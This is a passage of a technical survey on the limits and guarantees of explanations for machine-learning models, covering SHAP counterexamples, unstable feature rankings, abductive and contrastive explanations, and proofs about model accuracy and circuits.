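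The theorem requires a feature that can vary continuously around the input and a baseline that includes values outside the region of interest. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain the constructed functions. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, but linear models do not. In a linear model, the scores reveal each feature's effect, once the user allows for how far the feature is from its baseline average. The proof covers the usual implementation of SHAP, which treats features as independent. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for Lundberg and Lee's original definition but have not proved one.

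This limit affects two practical tasks. The first is recourse, advising someone how to change an input to get a better output. A rejected applicant may want to know whether a higher or lower value of some feature would help, and the scores alone can't guarantee a better answer than a coin toss. The second is finding spurious features, which should not affect the output but might. If a hospital wants to know whether a watermark on X-ray images affects its model's output, a score of zero for the watermark doesn't rule that out.

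Recourse can also conflict with stability. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a theorem by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven about inputs where the right advice switches from raising a feature to lowering it. Near such inputs, a method whose scores change continuously can give the wrong advice.

### How often do the scores mislead in practice?

Specificity and sensitivity measure the worst case. A rule could fail on a few contrived models and still work well on the networks people train, so the theorem alone does not show that SHAP scores are uninformative.

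Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence about more typical cases. One is a calculation for models of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, where n is fixed and a comes from a normal distribution. They conclude that the score and the model's slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. However, their proof leaves out the average value of x in the baseline, so it works only if that average is zero. With n = 2 and a single baseline point at 0.9, the signs differ about 1 per cent of the time.

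The other evidence comes from experiments on eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks and chose 20 test inputs. They shifted one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction and recorded how the output changed. Then they checked whether the attribution scores predicted the better direction and identified the features with the largest effects.

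SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum value as the baseline than with zeros, but users can't know in advance which baseline suits their task. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

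These results are weaker evidence against SHAP than they first appear. In the recourse test, a higher score counts as a reason to raise the feature, a rule Bilodeau and colleagues take from published applications. This rule fails even for f(x) = x. At x = 0.25 the score is −0.25, because the output is below average, yet raising x still raises the output. A more careful rule would account for whether the feature is above or below its baseline average, but the experiment doesn't show how well such a rule would do. The image experiments scored individual pixels, which seldom matter much on their own, so we can learn little from them about methods that score whole regions.

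### Querying the model directly

The simplest way to find out what happens when a feature changes is to change it and run the model again. One extra query at x = 0.8 distinguishes f from g. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated queries can detect a spurious feature with high probability if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

Without a limit on how fast the output can change, a large effect could fit in a tiny gap between queries. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature, and we want to detect any change of at least 0.01 as the feature increases by up to 0.05. If such a change occurs, the output must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that range. Eleven random queries in the range will then find a difference with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 91 per cent. If the feature has no effect, the test never raises a false alarm.

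The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that testing ten pixels of a watermark with more than 90 per cent sensitivity takes about 20,000 queries. This is practical for many models, but testing every combination of pixels in a photograph this way would be impractical.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient, wherever it exists, reliably shows whether a model's output is sensitive to a feature within some small distance of the input. That distance depends on the model and may be too small to help an applicant who needs to know the effect of earning another £5,000.

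### Can one ranking serve every equally good model?

Another problem is that when features are correlated, retraining a model can change which ones it relies on. In a lender's data, for example, income and the debt-to-income ratio usually carry much of the same information. Two training runs with different random seeds may therefore produce equally accurate models, one relying mainly on income and the other on the ratio.

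In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values across many inputs. They call a ranking faithful to a model if it follows the model's importance scores, stable if it is the same for all the models, and complete if it orders every pair of features. This sense of completeness is unrelated to attribution completeness.

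Their theorem is that no ranking can have all three properties if two models order a pair of features in opposite ways. The proof is that a complete ranking must put either income or the debt ratio first, and a stable ranking must make the same choice for both models, so the ranking contradicts one of them.

The conclusion is hard to dispute, but it depends on the premise that such models exist. Caraker and colleagues defend the premise with a symmetry argument. If two features play exactly the same role in the data, swapping them in a trained model gives an equally accurate model that ranks them in the opposite order. To show that training would produce both orders, they also need to show that a model almost never gives the two features exactly equal importance, and they acknowledge that their argument for this step is informal.

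Real features seldom play exactly the same role. Caraker and colleagues tested what happens when one feature has a larger true effect than the other, and measured how often two retrained models disagreed about the order:

| Correlation between features | Equal effects | Effects differ by 0.2 | Effects differ by 0.5 | Effects differ by 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
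| 0.8 | 52% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 27% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

At a correlation of 0.7, a modest difference in effects eliminates the disagreement, while at 0.99 even a large one barely reduces it. The middle of the table is less certain, because a finer experiment in the same preprint found no disagreement at a correlation of 0.9 once the effects differed by 0.2. The table shows 48 per cent for the same setting.

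Caraker and colleagues also report unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets, which suggests that the problem is common, although most pairs of features in those datasets may still be stable. Analysts can check their own model by retraining it several times and comparing the rankings.

### What the machine-checked proof establishes

Caraker and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. For the main theorem, this check shows that the conclusion follows from the premise. Whether a particular lender's models satisfy the premise depends on their data and training, so Lean can't confirm it.

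Other results in the preprint rest on additional assumptions that Caraker and colleagues entered as axioms. One is a formula for gradient boosting, a method that builds many decision trees one after another. Under this formula, the trees use one of two correlated features more often than the other by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.9 the predicted factor is 5.26, but the measured factors ranged from about 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. Caraker and colleagues therefore describe their formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

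The checking was still useful because it exposed two inconsistencies in an earlier version of the axioms. But it covers only the statements the researchers formalised, not their descriptions of other work. For example, in the preprint they wrongly credit Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, even though SHAP has both properties.

### Averaging over retrained models

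Caraker and colleagues propose dropping the requirement to rank every pair of features. Their method, DASH, trains several models independently, averages each feature's importance across them, and reports a tie when the difference between two averages is too small to distinguish from noise. The lender keeps using its original model, so its predictions don't change.

Averaging makes rankings more stable, but less than claimed. According to the preprint's summary, 25 models will bring the rate of reversals below 1 per cent. In the preprint's test on artificial data, the rate fell from 16–19 per cent for single models to 3–4 per cent. For one pair of measurements in a breast cancer dataset, the order still reversed 29.8 per cent of the time with 25 models, and the reversals stopped only with 50.

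A larger concern is that the average describes what models trained this way tend to rely on, and the deployed model may rely on something else. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a lender could tell a rejected applicant that income and the debt ratio were jointly the main reasons. If the deployed model ignores the debt ratio, that statement is false even though it is stable. The average suits a researcher who wants to know which features are generally useful for prediction. Someone explaining an actual decision needs the scores of the model that made it, perhaps with a warning that retraining could change them, which Caraker and colleagues recommend for developers debugging a deployed model.

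Explanations of internal mechanisms face a related difficulty, since several different circuits can account for the same behaviour of a single network.

### Can an explanation be simpler than the model and still exact?

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, considers explanations that are themselves functions, so they give an output for every input and can stand in for the model. He measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. He proves that an explanation less complex than the model must differ from the model on at least one input.

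This follows almost directly from the definition. If the explanation matched the model on every input, its short program would also compute the model's function, so the model could not be more complex than the explanation.

Under the theorem, a large network can still have a short, exact explanation. If a network with a billion parameters follows the toy loan rule perfectly, its function has a very short program, and "high income and at least one of no default and collateral" is an exact explanation. We cannot generally work out how complex a given network's function is, because no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity for every function.

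The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a SHAP chart, which lists scores for one output. Those scores don't predict the model's outputs for other inputs, so there is no second function to compare with the model. The theorem does apply to LIME's linear formula if someone uses the formula as a substitute for the whole model.

One differing input may not matter much, so the practical question is how large the disagreement must be. Rao gives stronger results on this, but at least two of them are wrong as stated:

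- He claims that for a random yes-or-no function, any explanation slightly shorter than the full table of outputs must be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. But a program could store the correct outputs for 60 per cent of the inputs and answer "no" for the rest. It would be much shorter than the full table and wrong on only about 20 per cent of inputs.
- He gives a minimum error for simple explanations of any function whose rate of change has a known limit. A constant function satisfies that condition, and a single number explains it without error.

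He is right that an explanation that only has to match the model near one input never needs to be more complex than one that has to match it everywhere. If the output changes slowly enough, a constant may be accurate within a small region, even though a description of the whole function would be very long.

Rao also states, as a "regulatory impossibility" theorem, that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. If negligible error means an exact match on every possible input, these goals do conflict for any model whose function is too complex for people to understand. If it means a low error rate on the inputs the system actually receives, whether they conflict depends on the model and has to be measured.

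The blog post *The Explainability Trilemma* gives the example of a model that reads retinal scans. A simple explanation might match the model on every realistic scan and fail only on combinations of measurements that no eye could have. That explanation would be good enough for clinical use as long as the clinic keeps receiving the same kinds of scan.

The post also argues that several regulatory frameworks overlook the trade-off, including Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that use them. That wording doesn't require an exact match on every input, so Rao's theorem doesn't make the requirement impossible to meet. But the theorem gives regulators a reason to state how much error they will accept and on which inputs.

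### Narrower guarantees

Each of these theorems rules out a universal guarantee but leaves room for narrower ones, such as a guarantee that covers only a restricted class of models. For example, a lender can build a model whose output never falls as income rises. The lender can then promise every applicant, without needing attribution scores, that a higher income won't count against them if nothing else changes.

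A guarantee can also cover fewer comparisons or fewer inputs. An analyst can rank only the pairs of features whose order stays the same across retrained models, although a finite number of training runs can support the claim that the order is stable without proving it. A developer can try to prove that a simple rule matches the model throughout a specified region, such as all applicants without collateral, and make no claim about anyone else.

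Someone still has to check that the assumptions hold. For example, the guarantee for direct queries requires a limit on how fast the output can change, which may be difficult to establish for a large network. Other proofs become possible when the claim covers only a single output. Researchers in formal logic have found yes-or-no models in which SHAP ranks features wrongly, and they use the same tools to prove which feature values are enough to determine a particular decision.

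## What can be proved about why a model gave one output?

For some models, software can prove which feature values were enough to produce an output and which changes would have altered it. Researchers in formal logic call these abductive and contrastive explanations, respectively. Some of these researchers use them to argue that SHAP misleads people even when its scores are computed exactly.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

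Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, set out the standard definitions. Let f be the model and v the input we want to explain. A set S of features is sufficient if

for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

A set of input features is sufficient for an output if the output stays the same whenever those features keep their values, even if the other features change. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we remove any feature from it.

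A set Y of features can change the output if

there is a possible input x such that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and f(x) ≠ f(v)

A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can change the output, but no longer can if we remove any feature from the set. For models that output a number, both definitions usually treat two outputs as equal if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance.

The toy loan model approves applicants who have a high income and either no default, collateral, or both. For an applicant who has all three features, the abductive explanations are {income, no default} and {income, collateral}. The contrastive explanations are {income} and {no default, collateral}, because the applicant would lose the loan by losing either the high income or both of the other features.

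Each kind of explanation determines the other. A sufficient set must share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, since otherwise the output could change while the sufficient set stayed fixed. Any set that shares a feature with every contrastive explanation is also sufficient, because the features outside it can't change the output. The abductive explanations are therefore the minimal sets that "hit" every contrastive explanation. In the example, such a set needs income to hit {income}, and either no default or collateral to hit {no default, collateral}. Likewise, the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that hit every abductive explanation, and both {income} and {no default, collateral} do so.

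An abductive explanation contains no unnecessary feature, but it isn't always the shortest one. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that approves anyone who is over 20 and borrowing for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. If an applicant meets all these conditions, the approval has three abductive explanations: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}.

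### Finding an explanation

The basic procedure is a deletion algorithm. It starts with all the features fixed, drops one, and asks a solver whether the output is still certain. If not, it restores the feature. For the applicant with all three features, it proceeds as follows:

| Feature dropped | Features still fixed | Is approval certain? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | No default, collateral | No, the model rejects low incomes | Restore |
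| No default | Income, collateral | Yes | Leave out |
| Collateral | Income | No, the applicant could have a default and no collateral | Restore |

The result is {income, collateral}. If the algorithm tried to drop collateral before it tried to drop no default, it would find {income, no default} instead. One pass is enough. Fixing fewer features can never make the output more certain, so a feature that the algorithm had to restore would still be needed after later deletions.

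There is one question per feature, so the running time depends mainly on how hard each question is. The questions are easy for a model whose output never falls when a feature rises. To check whether approval is certain, we set the features that are free to vary to their lowest values and run the model once. Researchers have also found polynomial-time algorithms for decision trees and linear classifiers, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

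Finding one explanation is computationally hard for random forests and neural networks. Each solver call searches for an input that keeps the fixed features but changes the output, and in the worst case the search time grows exponentially. Deciding whether a feature appears in any abductive explanation can be harder still. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, note that this problem is in general complete for a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP, although it is tractable for decision trees.

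### How large a model can be

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that exact methods struggle beyond networks with a few dozen non-linear units or a small number of inputs. Recent methods handle much larger networks but prove something weaker, because they let the features outside the explanation vary only within a distance ε of their original values. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) also defines sufficiency in this restricted way. For example, if pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.25, a black pixel can become dark grey but not white. The proof then covers moderate changes to an image but not replacing part of it.

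The solver often cannot settle even the restricted questions within its time limit. The deletion algorithm then has to keep the feature, although it may be unnecessary. De Palma and colleagues show this for a network with roughly 230,000 units that classifies handwritten digits, where the explanation of one image covered so many pixels that it was of little use.

One method uses a solver to sort pixels into three groups. The solver has proved that the pixels in the first group can vary together without changing the output. For those in the second, it has found an altered image that changes the output, and for the rest it reached no answer. In one example, the pixels known to matter covered only a small part of the image and pointed to a recognisable change from one digit to another.

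The method proves that certain pixels can safely vary, but a pixel it labels "matters" may not change the output on its own. When the method examines a pixel, it also lets the unresolved ones vary, so the change in output may depend on them. De Palma and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that classifies tumours from nine measurements. The eighth measurement could safely vary while the unresolved seventh stayed fixed, but it appeared to matter once the seventh could vary too.

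Another way to save time is to drop many features at once, but checking each feature separately can't show that this is safe. In the loan example, the applicant can lose either "no default" or "collateral" and still get the loan, but not both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates an upper limit on how much each feature could help a rival answer. It drops a group of features only if the sum of their limits is too small to overturn the model's answer. Because the limits are cautious, the remaining set is certainly sufficient but may include unnecessary features. Boumazouza and colleagues estimate how many by comparing the set with a minimal explanation where they can compute one. They report the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a type of deep image network, on small colour photographs, for which exact methods are impractical.

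### The case against SHAP

Marques-Silva, Huang and their co-authors call a feature relevant to an output if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation or, equivalently, at least one contrastive explanation. They then ask whether SHAP gives relevant features non-zero scores and irrelevant features scores of zero.

It doesn't always. The smallest counterexample, from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, has two yes-or-no features and four equally likely inputs. One version of it is:

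| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model outputs 1 for the input (1, 1), and this is the output to explain. When x₁ is 1, the output is 1 for any value of x₂, so {x₁} is the only abductive explanation and x₂ is irrelevant.

The SHAP scores depend on how the expected output changes as we reveal the features. It is 0.75 with nothing known, 1 with x₁ known, 1.25 with x₂ known and 1 with both known. Revealing x₁ raises the expected output by 0.25 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if it comes second, so its score, the average of the two changes, is 0. Revealing the irrelevant feature x₂ raises it by 0.5 if it comes first and leaves it unchanged if it comes second, so its score is 0.25. A user who reads the scores as importance for this output would conclude that only x₂ matters.

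Létoffé and colleagues extend the counterexample to continuous models with a limit on how fast the output can change, and to models that are differentiable any number of times. The problem therefore isn't confined to yes-or-no features or sudden jumps.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked how common such conflicts are by computing exact Shapley values for every non-constant yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features. There are 65,534 such functions with 16 inputs each, or about a million cases. The last column below divides the number of conflicts they counted by the number of cases:

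| Conflict | Functions with at least one conflict | Conflicts per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 74.6 |
| An irrelevant feature scores higher in size than a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0 |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1 |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score in size | 1.9% | 0.2 |

The percentages of functions can make the problem look worse than it is, because a function counts if even one of its 16 inputs produces a conflict. The most serious conflict, in which an irrelevant feature is ranked first, affects only about one case in 600. The study also gives every possible function equal weight, although trained models are not a random sample of functions. It proves that the conflicts exist and are not rare among possible functions, but it can't establish how often they occur in a bank's or a hospital's model.

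The SHAP tool also introduces estimation errors. Huang and Marques-Silva compared its output with exact Shapley values on 3,200 inputs to decision trees trained on six small datasets. The tool ranked all the features in the correct order for only 3.5 per cent of the inputs. Better estimates would fix these errors but would not remove the counterexamples.

### Must an irrelevant feature score zero?

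Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. Their conclusion depends on whether a score should measure relevance as they define it.

In the loan model, consider an applicant with high income and no past default but no collateral. The only abductive explanation of the approval is {income, no default}, so collateral is irrelevant, yet it gets a SHAP score of −1/12. Revealing the lack of collateral lowers the expected output from 3/8 to 1/4 if it comes first, and from 3/4 to 1/2 if it comes just after income, and changes nothing in the other orders. The study would count this score as a conflict, but the score correctly reflects that a lack of collateral makes the model less likely to approve applicants in general. It is misleading only if someone reads it as a measure of what this approval depended on.

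The main example in *Explainability is NOT a Game* is harder to excuse. A decision tree outputs 1 only if feature 1 is off and exactly one of the other three features is on. When all four are off, it outputs 0. The only abductive explanation for this output is the set of features 2, 3 and 4, yet they score −0.120 each, while the irrelevant feature 1 scores 0.172. Anyone who ranks the features by the size of their scores will wrongly name feature 1 as the main reason for the 0.

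The positive sign is arguably correct, because feature 1 being off pushes the output towards 1. If feature 1 were on, the output would be 0 whatever the other features were, so anyone who wants to turn the 0 into a 1 has to keep it off. Neither the abductive nor the contrastive explanations include this fact. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence of the score because feature 1 plays no part in producing the 0 or changing it. The score is a bad answer to the question "why 0?", but it still contains useful information.

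*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), another paper in the series, also anticipates the objections that other versions of the Shapley value exist and that the examples are artificial. Using a different version does not necessarily help. In the two-feature counterexample, comparing (1, 1) with (0, 0) instead of with the average input gives 0.5 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, so the irrelevant feature, x₂, still ranks first. In response to the objection about artificial examples, the paper offers some first results from publicly available classifiers and challenges SHAP's defenders to identify families of models for which SHAP scores are provably not misleading. This demand is reasonable in high-stakes settings, where users need to know whether their own model is affected.

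In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues call for reassessing the most significant conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. The counterexamples justify reassessment where researchers used a SHAP score to claim that a particular output did or didn't depend on a feature. They are less damaging where researchers used SHAP to find candidate features and then tested them another way.

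### Corrected scores

*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the conflicts to one choice in the definition of SHAP, which is to use the expected output as the value of each set of known features. The proposed correction instead assigns a set 1 if it is sufficient for the output and 0 if it isn't, then averages over all orders as before. A feature gets credit only in the orders where revealing it makes the known features sufficient.

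In the two-feature counterexample, x₁ completes a sufficient set in both orders, so it scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. For the loan applicant without collateral, the two kinds of score are:

| Feature | SHAP score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| No default | 7/24 | 1/2 |
| No collateral | −1/12 | 0 |

A corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. It depends only on whether the output changes, so it also works for models that output categories instead of numbers, but it can't show how much the output changes or in which direction. Corrected scores are never negative, so this applicant would not learn that collateral could have helped in a weaker application.

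The guarantee also makes the scores hard to compute. Any method that gives zero to exactly the irrelevant features also identifies the relevant ones. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for a class of logical circuits on which the original Shapley values are easy to compute. So no algorithm can compute corrected scores quickly for all these circuits unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) likewise argues that the replacement values are at least as hard to compute as the original ones.

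A tool called nuSHAP makes the calculation practical by sampling the orders. For complex models, it also replaces the proof of sufficiency with a check on a sample of inputs. A set of features passes if every sampled input that agrees with the original on those features has the same output. This check takes polynomial time, but the guarantee covers only the sample. If the sample contains no one with high income, a past default and no collateral, high income alone will pass as sufficient for a loan.

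The 2026 overview compares nuSHAP with SHAP on eleven datasets, using the same samples for both. On the ten tabular datasets, nuSHAP took between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds per input on average, while SHAP took between nearly zero and 28 seconds. On images of handwritten digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds and SHAP took 281.

Létoffé and colleagues also measured how well the two tools agreed on the five most important features, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers and about 0.7 on another small one, but below 0.2 on some of the larger ones and 0 on the digits. They describe this as "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the smaller datasets. Low overlap shows that the choice of tool matters, but it isn't independent evidence that SHAP is wrong, because the tools are designed to measure different things.

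### Inputs that never occur

An abductive explanation has to hold for every possible combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur. Suppose the lender accepts applications from people with a past default only if they offer collateral. Then every high-income applicant has either collateral or no past default, and the model approves them all. Among real applicants, {income} is sufficient. The unrestricted definition adds a second feature only to rule out high-income people with a past default and no collateral, who can't apply.

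The counterexamples to SHAP can also depend on inputs that never occur, because they treat all combinations of feature values as equally likely. Suppose (0, 0) never occurs in the two-feature example and the other three inputs are equally likely. The expected output when neither feature is known becomes 7/6, and the other expected outputs stay the same. The scores become about −0.21 for x₁ and 0.04 for x₂. The irrelevant feature, x₂, still has a non-zero score, but the relevant feature's score is now larger in absolute value.

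We can repair the definition by replacing "every possible input" with "every input that satisfies these constraints". The explanation can then be shorter and still be proved, provided the constraints are correct. If the lender later drops its collateral requirement, {income} will no longer guarantee approval. A simpler restriction, used by the methods for large networks, is to limit each feature to a small range around its original value. This requires no knowledge of the data, but it doesn't exclude strange inputs, because small changes to several features can produce a combination that never occurs.

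### Large and numerous explanations

A proved explanation can still be too long to read. One remedy is to accept a set of features that keeps the output the same for most inputs instead of all. In the loan model, high income alone is enough for approval in three of the four combinations of the other features, so someone willing to accept 75 per cent certainty could use {income} as the explanation. Biradar and colleagues describe such probabilistic explanations as trading precision for smaller size.

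One output can also have many abductive explanations, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the number of features. Showing only one can mislead. In Biradar and colleagues' example, an applicant who receives only {age, purpose} can't tell that their credit score was enough by itself. A lender could also choose whichever explanation suits it, as it could with counterfactuals.

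Biradar and colleagues propose combining all the explanations into a score for each feature. Two of their three methods come from the study of voting power. The Holler-Packel index counts the explanations that contain the feature. The Deegan-Packel index also counts them, but an explanation with k features contributes only 1/k. The responsibility index uses only the shortest explanation that contains the feature and gives it 1/k. All three give zero to irrelevant features. For the two examples, they give:

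| Feature | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model: income | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Toy model: no default, collateral (each) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second lender: age, purpose (each) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second lender: credit score, bank balance (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Holler-Packel index gives age and credit score equal importance at the second lender, although a good credit score is enough for approval and age is not. The responsibility index separates those two, but in the toy model it gives income the same score as collateral, even though the applicant can't get the loan without a high income. The Deegan-Packel index separates both pairs, but it gives the toy model's income the same score as the second lender's credit score, although only the credit score is enough by itself. Biradar and colleagues prove that each index is the only one to satisfy its own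 list of conditions. As with SHAP, someone still has to decide which conditions suit the purpose.

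## What can be proved about a model's internal mechanism?

Abductive explanations depend only on a model's outputs, so networks A and B, which follow the same loan rule by different steps, have the same abductive explanations. Proofs about internal mechanisms must be based on the steps themselves. Researchers have used an account of a model's mechanism to prove how accurate the model is, and have proved that a circuit matches the whole network over a range of inputs. Others have tried to certify that a circuit survives changes to the data used to find it. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, aims to derive good estimates from a network's parameters, a weaker goal than proof.

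### Turning an account of the mechanism into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with different random seeds. Each model has to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can run a model on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, to find its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent across the 151 models. Running every input is a complete proof, but each extra number in the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64. Understanding the mechanism should make a shorter proof possible.

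The models have a single attention head, a component that takes a weighted average of information from the positions in the input. Gross and colleagues found that the head gives more weight to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The head then copies what it attends to into the output, so the model usually outputs the largest number. A separate path runs directly from the last number to the output and has little effect.

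A proof about a model's accuracy can combine a program with a mathematical argument. The program takes the model's parameters and computes a number, and the argument shows that, for any model of the same type, this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular model therefore gives a proved lower bound on that model's accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A program that always returns 0 gives a very short proof, but the bound is useless because accuracy can't be below 0.

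The mechanism allows the program to check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Take the input 12, 50, 7, 30. Because attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of 12 and 7 can't do more to cause an error than copies of the worse of the two could. So if the model is right on all the simplified inputs that can be built from these four numbers with the same largest and last number, it must be right on the original too. There are at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations of three numbers, and the program assumes the least favourable order for each. It also calculates the effects of the attention head and the direct path once and reuses them.

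Even shorter proofs avoid considering three numbers together. They find the worst case for each part of the model separately and add the results. This takes little computation, but the total can be worse than any case that actually occurs. For example, two terms might depend on the same number. When the number is small, the terms are 0 and 10, and when it is large, they are 10 and 0. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives 0. Gross and colleagues close some of this gap by moving the predictable part of one term into the other before taking the minimums.

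They tried 102 strategies in all. These are the average results for five of them:

| What the program does | Proved accuracy | Operations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Checks inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Adds separate worst cases, after moving predictable parts | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Adds separate worst cases without that step | 34.9% | 2 million |
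| Simplifies the direct path, with a crude limit on the error | 0.0003% | 2 million |

A better account of the mechanism shortens the proof because it lets the program treat many inputs as one case. It also tightens the bound, because the program has to assume the worst case for anything the account leaves out, and a better account leaves out less. Researchers who test a circuit by ablation usually replace the unexplained parts with zeros or typical values. The program in effect replaces them with the values that would lower the accuracy most, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation.

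They checked this by comparing models. Some of their proofs assume that the attention head responds only to the size of each number, in one fixed pattern. Models closer to this pattern tended to have tighter bounds. Even for the strategy with the clearest trend, though, closeness explained only about 41 per cent of the variation in the bound.

A bound of this kind concerns the model's accuracy and doesn't prove that the account of its mechanism is right. Running every input through the model gives the best bound without any account, and a wrong account would still give a valid bound, though probably a poor one. The evidence for an account is that it yields a short proof of a tight bound. The 95.3 per cent bound is impressive by this measure, since its proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input. The shorter proofs use more of the detailed account but give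 much weaker bounds, either because the account misses something or because the proofs use it inefficiently.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger models is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The attention head's preferences come from multiplying four matrices, which are tables of numbers. Replacing the product with a simple pattern causes only a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying saves computation and also introduces only a small error in each. But the program must then compute its bound for the worst possible combination of the four errors. The resulting error limit is orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which makes the accuracy bound worthless.

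Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and the total error has magnitude 1. If their signs are independent and random, the magnitude is usually around 0.1. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it shows that the errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why they cancel.

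Ladner and Althoff's bounds for GPT-2 avoid part of this problem because they start afresh at each layer. Gross and colleagues tested their method on another 604 models with lists of various lengths, but all were one-layer, attention-only transformers. Ordinary language models have many layers and also contain multilayer perceptrons, which the proofs don't handle. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions with estimates of the typical case.

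### Proving that a circuit matches the network

Most methods for finding circuits remove components from a network as long as its output on some sample inputs barely changes. The removed components are replaced with other values, which is called patching, and the resulting circuit may depend on those values and on the samples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces the sample checks with proofs that cover continuous ranges.

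Their first guarantee covers a region Z of inputs, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given photograph. Let f be the network, C the circuit, α a fixed set of replacement values for everything outside the circuit, and δ a tolerance. The circuit is input-robust if

for every input z in Z: |C(z, with the rest fixed at α) − f(z)| ≤ δ

The second guarantee keeps the input x fixed and varies the replacement values instead. The circuit is patching-robust if

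for every α that the removed components produce on some input in Z: |C(x, with the rest fixed at α) − f(x)| ≤ δ

Network B from the loan example shows that a circuit can meet the first guarantee without meeting the second. The network approves an applicant if either of two checks succeeds. The first requires sufficient income and no past default, and the second requires sufficient income and collateral. Suppose the circuit contains only the first check, and we fix the second at "fail". The circuit then gives the same decision as the network for every applicant without a past default, because collateral makes no difference to them. But the second check succeeds for some of these applicants, and if we fix it at "succeed" instead, the circuit approves everyone, including people with low incomes whom the network rejects. The circuit is therefore input-robust for applicants without a default,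 but not patching-robust for an applicant with a low income.

Hadad and colleagues obtain the proofs from a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's output meets a given condition for every input in a given set. The verifier calculates limits on the network's possible outputs, and if these are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into smaller cases.

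These guarantees compare two networks, but a verifier normally handles one at a time. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network and check whether the gap between the two outputs can exceed δ. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input. For patching robustness, they receive different inputs, and the full network passes its internal values to the circuit as replacements.

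They tested the method on four small image models and compared it with an ordinary search that checks agreement on samples. These are the results for input robustness:

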